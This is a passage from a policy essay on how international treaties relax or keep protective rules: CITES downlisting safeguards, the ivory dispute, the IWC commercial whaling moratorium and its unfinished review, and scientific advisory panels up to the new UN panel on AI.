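The parties describe all these figures as examples, because no single number could suit both whales and orchids. This lets them use one set of criteria for tens of thousands of species, but it also means a government can nearly always find an argument for voting as it prefers.

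### What the parties require before they relax protection

Annex 4 of the resolution sets out the precautionary measures. If the parties are uncertain about a species' status or about the effect of trade on it, they must act in the best interest of its conservation. The annex then turns this principle into specific steps:

1. A species in Appendix I must first move to Appendix II. The parties must monitor the effects of trade for at least two intervals between conferences before they remove it altogether.
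2. To move to Appendix II, the species must no longer meet the Appendix I criteria, and one of three safeguards must apply. Either nobody is likely to want to trade in it, and the move would not encourage trade in other Appendix I species; or the parties are satisfied with management and enforcement in the countries where it lives; or the proposal includes an export quota or similar limit, with effective enforcement in place. (Proposals for ranching follow separate rules.)
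3. The parties will not consider a downlisting proposal from a state with a reservation on that species unless the state agrees to give up the reservation within 90 days of the change.
4. If a country breaks the conditions of a quota, a standing committee of governments may recommend that all parties suspend trade with it in CITES-listed species. The committee may also ask Switzerland, as depositary, to propose moving the population back to Appendix I.
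5. A quota set for a limited period falls to zero when the period ends, and stays there until the parties set a new one.

Under the last rule, the permission to trade expires and the protection continues, which reverses the usual danger of a time limit. If the parties cannot agree on a new quota, exports stop. The rule on reservations is also useful because it prevents a state from staying outside a strict rule while it campaigns for a weaker one.

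Correcting a mistaken downlisting is harder. Moving the species back takes another two-thirds vote, so just over a third of the parties voting could keep it in Appendix II. The committee can act sooner, but only by recommending a suspension.

Annex 4 is part of a resolution, so it does not bind the parties as the convention does. At Samarkand they deleted the Caribbean monk seal directly from Appendix I because it is probably extinct. On a literal reading of the 2013 text, they should have moved it to Appendix II first. Skipping that step was harmless if the seal is extinct, but it shows that the parties can set aside their own safeguards.

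### Relaxations at the 2025 conference

The Guadalupe fur seal is a simple example of a successful downlisting. Mexico proposed moving it to Appendix II because its population was growing, and the parties agreed. The change took effect on 5 March 2026, 90 days after the conference closed. The next conference is due in Panama in 2028, so if the parties keep to their usual schedule and follow Annex 4, the earliest they could remove the seal from the appendices altogether is about 2031. It is too early to say whether legal trade will harm the seal.

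Kazakhstan's saiga antelope had a more impressive recovery, from 21,000 animals in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025. The species was already in Appendix II, but with an export quota of zero for wild animals. Kazakhstan asked the parties to lift the quota for its population. Mongolia, where saiga are still scarce, feared that legal exports would encourage poaching of its animals. The parties approved the change after Kazakhstan negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

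Other proposals to loosen the rules went to a vote:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Namibia's ivory stocks | 22 | 81 | 14 | 69 |
| Limited trade in southern white rhino, including horn | 31 | 70 | 18 | 68 |
| Downlisting of south-western black rhino, with horn sales | 28 | 80 | 9 | 72 |
| Downlisting of the peregrine falcon | 61 | 74 | 7 | 90 |
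| Downlisting of Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer | 69 | 38 | 18 | 72 |

All five failed in committee. The podocarp proposal fell three votes short, although almost twice as many states supported it as opposed it. Argentina had offered a zero export quota in committee. It offered one again in the final plenary, for wild specimens traded commercially, and this time the parties adopted the downlisting by consensus.

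Supporters of the falcon proposal had a good biological case. The conservation group BirdLife International told delegates that current data still put the species in the Red List's "least concern" category. Opponents said that the global data were insufficient. The sponsors accepted a zero quota for wild birds in commercial trade, but the proposal still failed. Canada had made the same proposal in 2016, when IWMC, a group that favours the sustainable use of wildlife, argued that it complied fully with Annex 4. IWMC's *Table of Recommendations on Proposals* (2021) sets out its reasons.

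The parties accepted weak evidence more readily when a proposal added protection. Britain, Japan, Monaco and Canada said that the rose hair tarantula did not meet the criteria for Appendix II, but they let the listing pass. The criteria still limited some additions. Tajikistan's proposal to list the striped hyena in Appendix I won 75 votes to 47, short of the required two thirds, after several governments said that the species did not qualify. The parties then agreed to list it in Appendix II. Harris and colleagues report that some delegates later blamed the Appendix I defeat on a failure to engage with local evidence, some of it published only in Russian.

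### The dispute over elephants and ivory

Elephants are a harder case than fur seals because one country's trade may endanger another country's animals. The 1989 listing ended legal commercial trade in ivory, but the parties also created a special procedure for moving some populations back to Appendix II. A panel of experts reviews each proposal.

The convention counts a geographically separate population as a species, so the parties can list the same animal differently in different countries. They first did this for African elephants in 1997. Today the populations of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe are in Appendix II, and all others are in Appendix I. Resolution Conf. 9.24 advises against such split listings in general because they are hard to enforce, since a customs officer cannot tell by looking whether a tusk, for example, came from Namibia or Kenya.

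Moving these populations to Appendix II did not reopen the ivory trade, because notes attached to the listing restrict what the four countries may export. But the parties permitted sales of stockpiled ivory in 1999 and 2008. Supporters say the revenue pays for conservation, and that countries that have protected their elephants should not be punished for it. Opponents say legal ivory stimulates demand and helps smugglers disguise the origin of poached tusks.

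The economist Solomon Hsiang and the ecologist Nitin Sekar argued in 2016 that the 2008 ivory sale had increased poaching, after looking for an abrupt change in records of illegally killed elephants around that time. Other researchers reanalysed the data and rejected that conclusion. A single sale is weak evidence either way. It could have affected ivory markets everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected group of elephants for comparison, and other changes at about the same time could have produced the same pattern.

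Under Annex 4, this uncertainty counts against trade, so opponents need only show that the 2008 sale might have caused poaching. That is reasonable when the possible damage is so serious, but it makes the question harder to resolve, because the parties are unlikely to permit another sale that would provide new evidence.

Neither side can get the two-thirds majority it needs. In 2016, thirteen countries, including Kenya, proposed returning the four southern elephant populations to Appendix I, but failed. In 2025, Namibia's proposal to sell ivory won only 21% of the votes cast. The split listing therefore continues by default, although many governments on both sides dislike it.

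### How long species wait for a listing

Caution about removing species can help only those that the parties have already listed. Frank and Wilcove (2019), in *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species*, checked whether and when CITES protected 958 species that the Red List identified as threatened by international trade. According to UChicago News' *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process*, 28% had no CITES protection. For 62%, protection either came after a delay of up to 19 years or had still not come after as many as 24. Delays were just as long for the most threatened species.

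The Independent's *Hundreds of endangered animals at risk of extinction* (2019) reports that CITES had already protected 36% of the species studied before they appeared on the Red List. The study measured only how long species waited to be listed, not whether listing helped them recover.

The two-thirds rule is probably not the main cause of the delay, since the parties adopted 46 of 52 proposals to change the controls on species at the 2022 conference. Even after a scientific warning, a species reaches the agenda only if a government writes a proposal and finds data to support it. A government that misses the deadline may wait three years for the next conference. But some governments may hold back proposals they expect to lose, which would make the two-thirds rule look less obstructive than it is.

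### Emperor penguins and the Antarctic consensus rule

The states that govern Antarctica by consensus faced a similar decision in May 2026. The IUCN had declared the emperor penguin endangered in April, mainly because the sea ice it breeds on now breaks up earlier in the year. At the annual Antarctic Treaty meeting in Hiroshima, conservation groups wanted governments to make the penguin a specially protected species, which would have led to restrictions on shipping and tourism. The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports that China strongly opposed this and Russia sided with China.

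According to the Japanese chair, Hideki Uyama, China accepted that the penguins' survival was at risk and that protecting them should be a priority, but called the designation "premature" and wanted governments to pursue alternatives. This differs from the usual objection that a measure is premature, because China did not deny the danger or say that scientists understood it too poorly. China could reasonably have doubted whether the measure would help, since limits on tourist ships do not stop sea ice from melting, though they would reduce the other pressures on the birds.

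Twenty-nine countries at the meeting had a say in decisions. Under the CITES voting rule, China and Russia could not have blocked the designation if the other 27 had supported it. They could have opted out, which might have exempted their own ships and tour operators from the new restrictions, but the restrictions would still have applied to those of the other countries. Because the meeting decided by consensus, the restrictions applied to no one. The governments affirmed that protecting the penguins was a priority and agreed to continue discussing how to do it.

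## A temporary ban whose review was never completed: the whaling moratorium

CITES parties can loosen a rule at any conference, though they ask for more evidence before doing so. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, set the limit for commercial catches at zero in 1982 and gave itself a deadline of 1990 to reconsider it. The limit is still zero, and the members have never agreed on what should replace it.

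Catch limits appear in the convention's Schedule, an annex that also covers hunting seasons, protected areas and the minimum size of whales that may be caught. Three quarters of the members voting yes or no can change the Schedule without ratification. Each change binds all members except those that object within about three months.

### What paragraph 10(e) promises

Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *The Schedule* contains the moratorium. It says that commercial catch limits for all stocks (groups of whales of one species living in a particular area) "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coast. The provision "will be kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the commission was to carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of how the zero limit had affected whale stocks and consider changing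 the provision and setting different limits.

This is a review clause because the paragraph sets a deadline for the review but no end date for the zero limit. The members have to consider other limits but don't have to adopt any, and the paragraph doesn't specify what happens if they miss the deadline.

The proposal passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to Caron's *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995). It needed 24 votes in favor. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against.

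Several supporters described the measure as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects their statements from the commission's records. Spain called it "just a temporary interruption of the activity", and St Lucia said it was not a total ban. If those two states had voted no, the vote would have been 23 to 9, short of the three-quarters majority the proposal needed. Britain had said a year earlier that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita worked for a Japanese fisheries institute and chose quotations that suit Japan's case, but it is hard to read them as support for a permanent ban.

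The International Whaling Commission's history of the decision gives two reasons for it. Members could not agree on catch limits because the scientific information was too uncertain, and they also had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling", a disagreement that, unlike the first, better science could not settle.

### How scientists proposed to set catch limits

The procedure in force in 1982 relied on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. Whalers could take up to 90% of this yield from a stock at the size that produces it. The allowance dropped by a tenth for every 1% the stock was below that size, so it reached zero at 10% below.

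Suppose a stock gives its maximum yield at 50,000 whales. Whalers could take 90% of that yield if the stock had 50,000 whales, 45% if it had 47,500, and none if it had 45,000. Counts made from ships can easily be wrong by more than 10%, so the same stock could qualify for a full hunt or complete protection depending on whose estimate the members believed.

The commission's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. It needs only two kinds of data: the number of whales caught in the past, and estimates of current numbers from surveys, with their margins of error. At its core is a simple formula for stocks above 54% of their size before whaling began:

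*catch limit = 3 × productivity × (current share of original size − 0.54) × number of whales*

Productivity here measures how quickly the stock can grow. For a stock of 50,000 whales at 74% of its original size, with a productivity of 0.02, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 50,000, or 600 whales a year. The limit is zero for a stock at or below 54% of its original size.

Nobody knows a stock's productivity or original size exactly, so the procedure repeats the calculation for many possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. It then sets the limit a little below the middle of the resulting range. Poor surveys leave more weight on the pessimistic values, which lowers the limit. If eight years pass without a new survey, the limit starts to fall each year until it reaches zero. Whaling countries therefore have to keep paying for surveys to keep hunting. The scientists tested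 the procedure on simulated whale populations over 100 years, including cases where whalers had under-reported past catches.

The committee's work answered a large part of the scientific question in paragraph 10(e). It did not show that whaling was safe everywhere, and even in 2004 the commission noted that the committee could give advice under the procedure for very few species and areas. But members no longer had to choose between trusting a doubtful estimate and banning all commercial whaling, because the procedure could set a smaller catch when estimates were uncertain.

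In 1993 the commission declined to put the procedure into effect, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned. Caron quotes him as saying that it was unacceptable for a body with a mandate to manage whaling to have no workable procedure for doing so. The members accepted the procedure soon afterwards, but left it out of the Schedule and agreed to keep the moratorium until they also had a system for inspecting whalers.

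### The inspection scheme that members never finished

The demand for inspectors was reasonable, because in the early 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed well over 100,000 whales during the previous decades. A catch limit does not work if whalers lie about their catches, and false records also spoil the data scientists use to calculate the next limit.

In 1994 the commission set up a working group to design the Revised Management Scheme, which would combine the catch procedure with inspection and enforcement. By 2001 delegates were arguing about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, how quickly whalers should report each kill, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay.

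In 2004 the commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package:

- Members would allow commercial whaling only in national waters for an initial period, such as five years.
- National inspectors and international observers would sail on whaling boats where practical.
- Countries would keep DNA registers and test whale meat on sale, and outsiders could check samples against the registers.
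- Paragraph 10(e) would become invalid on a specific day.

Some governments thought the proposal was a good basis for further work. Others objected that its checks were too weak, that it did not deal with sanctuaries, or that adopting an inspection scheme should not automatically end the moratorium. The last objection made the negotiation almost impossible to complete. Whaling states had little reason to accept expensive inspections of a hunt that might stay banned, and their opponents knew that agreeing on inspections would remove one of the remaining obstacles to whaling.

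Japan proposed its own version in 2005, which would also have lifted the moratorium. The proposal lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported that discussions were at an impasse, and the commission planned no further formal work on the scheme for the coming year.

Members then tried to limit the whaling already taking place. In 2010 the chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year interim period in which the commission would accept and supervise the hunts of the whaling countries, including Norway and Japan, in return for substantially smaller catches. Paragraph 10(e) would have stayed in the Schedule throughout. The members could not agree on the proposal. Morishita blames the media and campaign groups, who told the public that the deal would end the moratorium. He has a point, since fewer whales would have died if the whalers had kept to the deal. But opponents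 could reasonably fear that after approving commercial catches for ten years, the commission would find it very hard to return to zero.

### Why the limit stays at zero

Caron points out that the voting rule that made the moratorium hard to adopt also protects it. Because the paragraph required a reassessment but no new vote of approval, supporters have never had to win a second vote. They need only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to block any change.

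| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero commercial catch limits | 25 | 7 | 24 |
| 2005 | Japan's inspection scheme, ending the moratorium | 23 | 29 | 39 |
| 2018 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 48 |
| 2024 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 41 |

In 2006 supporters of whaling briefly had a majority. The commission voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to a campaign group's statement published by Scoop as *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. The declaration did not change the catch limits, because amending the Schedule would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. But if paragraph 10(e) had been due to expire that year unless members renewed it, the moratorium's 32 supporters would also have needed 49 votes to keep it.

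Japan tried to change the voting rule in 2018, at a meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada* describes a package that would have created a committee on sustainable whaling and lowered the three-quarters threshold to a simple majority. The members voted it down. A day earlier, they had approved a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and rejected killing whales for research. Morishita was chairing the commission at the time, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

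The same body also passed a ban with an expiry date in 1979, when it made the Indian Ocean a sanctuary from commercial whaling for ten years. Members extended the ban in 1989 and later made it indefinite, subject to a review in 2002. At that review they agreed to continue it, and did not discuss whether to set a date for another review. The expiry date gave opponents an opportunity that paragraph 10(e) never did, since just over a quarter of the votes could have ended the sanctuary in 1989 by blocking its extension. But the 1989 extension was not a demanding test, because the moratorium was already in force and a government that let the sanctuary lapse would not have opened the Indian Ocean to its whalers.

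A completed review may also change nothing. In 1994 the commission created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean around Antarctica. The ban there applies regardless of the condition of the stocks, and members review it every ten years. For the first review, in 2004, the Scientific Committee commissioned a report from outside experts. They concluded that the sanctuary was "not ecologically justified", had vague goals and gave "a false sense of security" because it did nothing about pollution or climate change. They recommended improving it rather than abolishing it. The ban continued because ending it would have required three quarters of the votes.

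### Objections, research permits and departures

States that wanted to hunt whales found four ways around the moratorium.

Norway objected in time, so paragraph 10(e) has never bound it. Norway suspended commercial whaling for a few years anyway and resumed in 1993, when the commission was still refusing to use the new catch procedure. Russia inherited the Soviet objection, which still stands. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.

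Iceland missed the deadline for objecting to the moratorium, but got around it by leaving the convention in 1992 and rejoining in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). Its government promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while members were making progress on the inspection scheme. Eighteen governments, including Britain, Australia and the United States, objected to the reservation, but Iceland remained a member and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

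Japan objected to the moratorium in 1982, then withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988 under American pressure. A US law required the government to cut a country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half if that country undermined the commission's work. Without the exemption its objection had given it, Japan turned to Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. The meat went on sale, and Caron cites a 1993 newspaper report in which residents of a Japanese whaling village complained that it ended up in expensive Tokyo restaurants.

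Australia challenged the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for the purposes of scientific research. It accepted that the programme broadly involved science, but found that its design, including the number of whales to be killed, was not reasonable for its stated aims. The judgment also limited the power of a commission majority to reinterpret the convention. Members had passed many resolutions urging states to use non-lethal methods, but the court held that those adopted without Japan's support could not count as an agreement between the parties on what Article VIII means.

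Japan began a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015. In December 2018, three months after the defeat at Florianópolis, it announced that it was leaving the convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

Canada had already left after the 1982 vote. According to Caron, it complained that the ban was inconsistent with measures the commission had just adopted to allow safe catches. It may also have worried that the commission would start regulating narwhals and belugas, which Canadians hunt. Canada cannot have left over a broken promise of review, because the review was not due for another eight years. Japan's case is different, since it spent three decades asking for the review to produce a catch limit, and Iceland's case falls between the two.

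Every departure reduced the number of states bound by the moratorium, but the practical effect is smaller than that suggests. Norway, Japan and Iceland together reported catching 825 whales in the year before the commission's 2024 meeting, according to ThePrint, compared with the tens of thousands that whalers killed each year in the 1960s.

### The Hobart meeting of 2026

The commission held its 70th meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 28 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, with support from Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the resolution set out a path to resuming commercial whaling. A resolution needs only a simple majority but cannot change the Schedule, so adopting this one would not have ended the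 moratorium.

The members never voted on it. Alberts reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the text on the last day. The ocean conservation group OceanCare instead reports in *IWC70* that the supporters themselves withdrew it because so many governments were opposed. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024, which were also withdrawn, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban on commercial whaling* (2026). The country has never hunted whales commercially, and observers cited by the newspaper attribute its position mainly to its relations with aid donors such as Japan.

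Opponents of whaling have also failed to win the majority they needed. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. In 2018 the proposal received 39 votes in favour and 25 against, with 3 abstentions, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. In 2024 it received 40 in favour and 14 against, according to *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, published by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. Kämmerer (2026), in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, notes that it failed by a single vote; it would have passed if one of the 14 opponents had voted yes.

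The sanctuary proposal fell four votes short in Hobart. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*, a German news report, reports Greenpeace's complaint that supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg did not attend. Those two countries' votes alone would not have closed the gap. Norway voted against the sanctuary in 2024, when its delegate said the proposal "represents all that is wrong" with the commission.

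A South Atlantic sanctuary would have had little immediate effect on whaling, because the commercial catch limit there is already zero. It would matter more if the moratorium ended, since whalers would still face a second ban that also took three quarters of the votes to remove. Whaling countries and their allies therefore had a reason to oppose the sanctuary even though none of them hunts in the South Atlantic. For years, the three-quarters rule has stopped a minority from lifting the moratorium and a clear majority from creating the sanctuary.

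Domestic politics may change whaling sooner than the commission does. Iceland's government has said it will introduce a bill in spring 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters. If that happened, Norway would be the only commission member still hunting whales commercially.

### A broken promise or a default that protected whales

Morishita reads paragraph 10(e) as an ordinary fisheries measure, in which governments stop a hunt when they lack information, collect it, and then set new limits. On this reading, the members who blocked new limits after the scientists had done their work broke the bargain on which the 1982 vote depended. The convention supports part of this argument. Article V requires changes to the Schedule to be based on scientific findings and to provide for the "conservation, development, and optimum utilization" of whales. Those words are hard to reconcile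 with a permanent ban on hunting a stock that can sustain it.

Defenders of the moratorium can reply that the members promised only to consider other limits, and that they have considered several and voted them down. The members also had good reason to distrust managed whaling, because whalers had nearly exterminated several species under the catch limits the commission had been setting since the 1940s. As with the CITES listings, wrongly allowing a hunt can do more lasting damage than wrongly banning one. On this view, the default worked because it kept whales protected while governments could not agree.

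OceanCare gives the moratorium too much credit by treating the recovery of some whale populations as proof that it worked. Humpback whales have increased by about 10% a year in several areas, but the commission had protected them from commercial whaling since the 1960s. By 1982 it had also banned factory ships from hunting most large whales other than minkes, and set nearly all sperm whale limits at zero. The moratorium mainly protected the stocks that whalers could still legally hunt, and prevented members from reopening hunts of the others one at a time.

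Unfinished science explains the delay fairly well until the early 1990s but much less well after that, at least for the minke stocks that scientists had surveyed best. If doubts about the data had been the main obstacle, opposition should have weakened as the data improved, and members could have allowed small hunts of those stocks while keeping the limit at zero for all others. Inspection was also a problem, but delegates had a list of practical solutions by 2004, and some governments would not have lifted the moratorium even with every solution in place.

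Those governments object to commercial whaling itself, so no survey of whale numbers could answer their objection. In Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, the British government calls the practice "unnecessarily cruel" and says it is working to end it worldwide. Cruelty was already part of Britain's position in 1981, when it said it might consider lifting the ban if whalers could hunt safely and kill humanely. It has since stopped suggesting that whalers could ever meet those conditions.

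Governments are entitled to change their aims, and many people would say this change was for the better. But the members could not write the new aim into the convention without the agreement of the whaling states, so they pursued it by leaving a temporary rule in place. This is stronger evidence for the prematurity objection than anything in the record of the Montreal Protocol or CITES, because states adopted the ban largely out of uncertainty and kept it after much of that uncertainty had gone. The 1982 text made it easy to keep the ban because it placed the duty to review on the commission as a whole. When 1990 passed without new catch limits, no individual government had broken a rule, so there was none that Japan could take to court.

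## Scientific advisory panels

The whaling commission's scientists worked out how to set cautious catch limits, and the members kept the limit at zero anyway. They could do this because nothing in the whaling convention requires governments to act on what the scientists tell them. Several other treaties and UN bodies also rely on scientific advisory panels, groups of experts who inform governments about a technical subject. How much a panel can do to keep a rule current depends on which of four jobs it has:

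- reporting the state of knowledge, such as how quickly the ozone layer is recovering;
- judging whether a case meets a criterion that governments have already written, such as the test for putting a chemical on a banned list;
- recommending a change to the rule, which usually means weighing costs as well as facts;
- triggering a decision, so that a finding by the experts forces governments to meet or vote, or changes the rule automatically.

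Governments readily let experts report but almost never give them the power to trigger action. The whaling scientists' procedure included an automatic trigger that would have begun lowering catch limits after eight years without a new survey, but member governments never put the procedure into effect.

Of the six bodies in the table, three advise on existing treaties or on climate change, one has been proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention, and two report on AI.

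| Body | Who appoints the members? | Who sets the questions? | How often does it report? | What must follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels | The parties decide the composition | The parties | At least every four years | The parties must assess their controls |
| Scientific Advisory Board, chemical weapons | The OPCW's Director-General | Mainly the Director-General | Regularly, and before each review conference | Nothing binding |
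| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A bureau elected by governments picks the authors | Governments approve the outline | Every five to eight years, plus special reports | Nothing binding |
| Proposed biological weapons mechanism | Each party names one expert; the review conference picks a smaller committee | The review conference and annual meetings | Every year | The parties consider the reports |
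| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly | Mostly the panel | Every year, plus short briefs | A presentation to governments |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair recruits writers; governments name advisers | The chair and writers, with the advisers | About once a year, plus updates | Nothing binding |

### The ozone panels and the engineers who sit on them

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess its rules every four years, and any adjustments must be based on these assessments. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene expert panels, which have a year to report. The parties must therefore review the rules even if no government has proposed a change. They may leave the rules unchanged, but the duty to review them recurs, whereas the whaling commission had a single deadline of 1990.

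The Montreal Protocol has three panels. One studies the ozone layer and the atmosphere, and another studies how extra ultraviolet radiation affects health, crops and ecosystems. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines whether industry can manage without the controlled chemicals. It does much of its work through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Many committee members are engineers whose employers make or use the chemicals, although they serve as individuals.

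Asthma inhalers show how the technology panel works. For years after the 1996 ban, manufacturers still used CFCs to propel the medicine, so governments applied for exemptions:

1. A government asked for a specific quantity of CFCs for inhalers.
2. The experts checked whether the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and whether a technically and economically feasible alternative existed.
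3. The panel recommended that the parties accept or refuse the request.
4. The parties decided.

The panel judged a criterion and recommended an outcome, but it could not grant or refuse an exemption itself.

Industry engineers are useful on such a panel because they know things that governments and university scientists do not, such as whether electronics factories can clean circuit boards without CFCs. A company that uses CFCs may exaggerate the difficulty of switching, but if the committee also includes an engineer from a competitor that has already switched, that engineer can correct the exaggeration. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the committees also helped to solve the problems they were assessing, because the experts exchanged solutions and took them back to their companies.

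The same people have a conflict of interest. An engineer whose company sells the old chemical has a reason to say no substitute works, and one whose company holds the patent on a substitute has a reason to say it is ready. These biases partly cancel out when companies want different things, but not if every company represented would lose from a ban, or if all of them prefer a profitable substitute to a cheap one that anybody can make.

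Exemptions for methyl bromide were harder to settle. Farmers in several countries, especially the United States, said they still needed the pesticide after the ban for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and a committee of experts had to judge how much they needed. Even with its advice, the parties failed in 2003 to agree on exemptions for 2005, mainly because the American request was so large, and they had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. The committee had the same kind of mandate as the one that dealt with inhalers, but a powerful government disagreed about which alternatives were feasible for its farmers.

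### Advice on chemical weapons and climate change

The Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW advises the organisation's Director-General, who passes its advice on to member states. The board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity, with rotating terms and an informal balance of regions and genders (UNIDIR, 2026). After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, the Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent. The board could describe the chemicals, but only a member state could propose adding them to the schedules.

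Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. Scientists write long assessments of published research, each with a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates approve the summary line by line, by consensus, with the authors present. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, but they cannot stop delegates from removing a true sentence they dislike. In 2014, for example, delegates cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

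Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dispute the science at the next climate negotiation, because it has already accepted every sentence of the summary. But delegates can weaken or remove statements that might later be used against their governments. Approval is also slow, so it would suit a subject that changes over decades better than one that changes in months.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that such bodies must balance governments' desire for assessments that fit political realities with scientists' need to be free from political influence in order to be credible. He cites climate change and biodiversity as evidence that this balance can lead to collective action. The climate panel has given governments a common account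 of the problem, but its reports do not oblige them to cut emissions, and many have done less than the science implies.

### The science mechanism drafted for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing panel. Its parties have relied on occasional expert meetings and on papers from national delegations. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) counts only twelve states, plus the Non-Aligned Movement as a group, that submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences. Countries with little biological research of their own therefore depend on what others choose to tell them.

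The working group that is trying to strengthen the convention has drafted a permanent mechanism with three parts. A Review Group would be open to one expert from each party. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do the more detailed work. Temporary working groups, each with at most 15 members, could study a narrow topic and bring in outsiders. In the October 2025 draft, the BWC Working Group set out the yearly routine:

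1. The review conference chooses broad themes, and the annual meeting of the parties may assign specific topics within them.
2. The Review Group meets for four days and writes a general review.
3. The Reporting Committee holds two meetings of three days each and adds findings and recommendations.
4. The parties receive both documents at their next annual meeting.

Delegates later argued over the timetable, because some wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider reports. According to CBW Events, they agreed on 19 August 2026 that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. This is a sensible compromise for a field in which a five-year-old report may be useless. The mechanism could only advise, because the draft explicitly denies it any authority over policy. Speakers at a UNIDIR event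 that month agreed that it should remain advisory.

The temporary groups are meant to handle sudden developments, but any government could probably stop one. Under the October draft, the mechanism's chair would propose a group in writing, and it would go ahead unless a party objected. Delegates agreed in February 2026 to require 60 days' notice before a group first meets, unless its members accept less. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that some states worried about an even slower procedure, in which only a review conference could create a group. Under that procedure, if biologists made an alarming discovery just after a conference, the parties might wait nearly five years before creating a group to study it.

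Delegates have also disagreed about how the experts should reach conclusions. Some want consensus reports, though many of them would accept a report that records competing views. Forman and colleagues say that independent advice based on consensus tends to be highly credible. But speakers at the UNIDIR event who had experience of other panels said that openly recording dissent is often more useful. Recording dissent looks safer here. If the experts had to agree on every sentence, a government's nominee could remove a finding that embarrassed the government without readers knowing. A nominee who dissented in writing would at least have to give reasons.

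States also disagree about how to choose the experts. In August 2026 Niger proposed that the selection should reflect fair regional representation, rather than only take it into account. Only the United States declined to join a consensus on resolving the disputed wording. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February delegates did not know what would happen if the review conference, which would appoint the Reporting Committee, could not agree on its members.

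Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in this field than in most sciences. The October draft allows members from biotechnology companies and from defence and military organisations. Military biologists are useful because they know a great deal about how someone might turn a microbe into a weapon, but a scientist in a biodefence programme may have to assess techniques that their own laboratory uses. Members would have to declare such conflicts to the chair, who could ask them to step aside. In August delegates discussed, but did not settle, what would happen to an expert who failed to declare a conflict and whether the government that nominated the expert would also be at fault. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has made such declarations himself, thinks experts take them seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation and cost them funding. That may be true of university scientists,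 but it is less persuasive for officials whose careers depend on a government that told them to keep quiet.

### What exists for AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Philippine news outlet Inquirer reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The members come from every region and include Americans, Chinese and a Russian. Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the two co-chairs.

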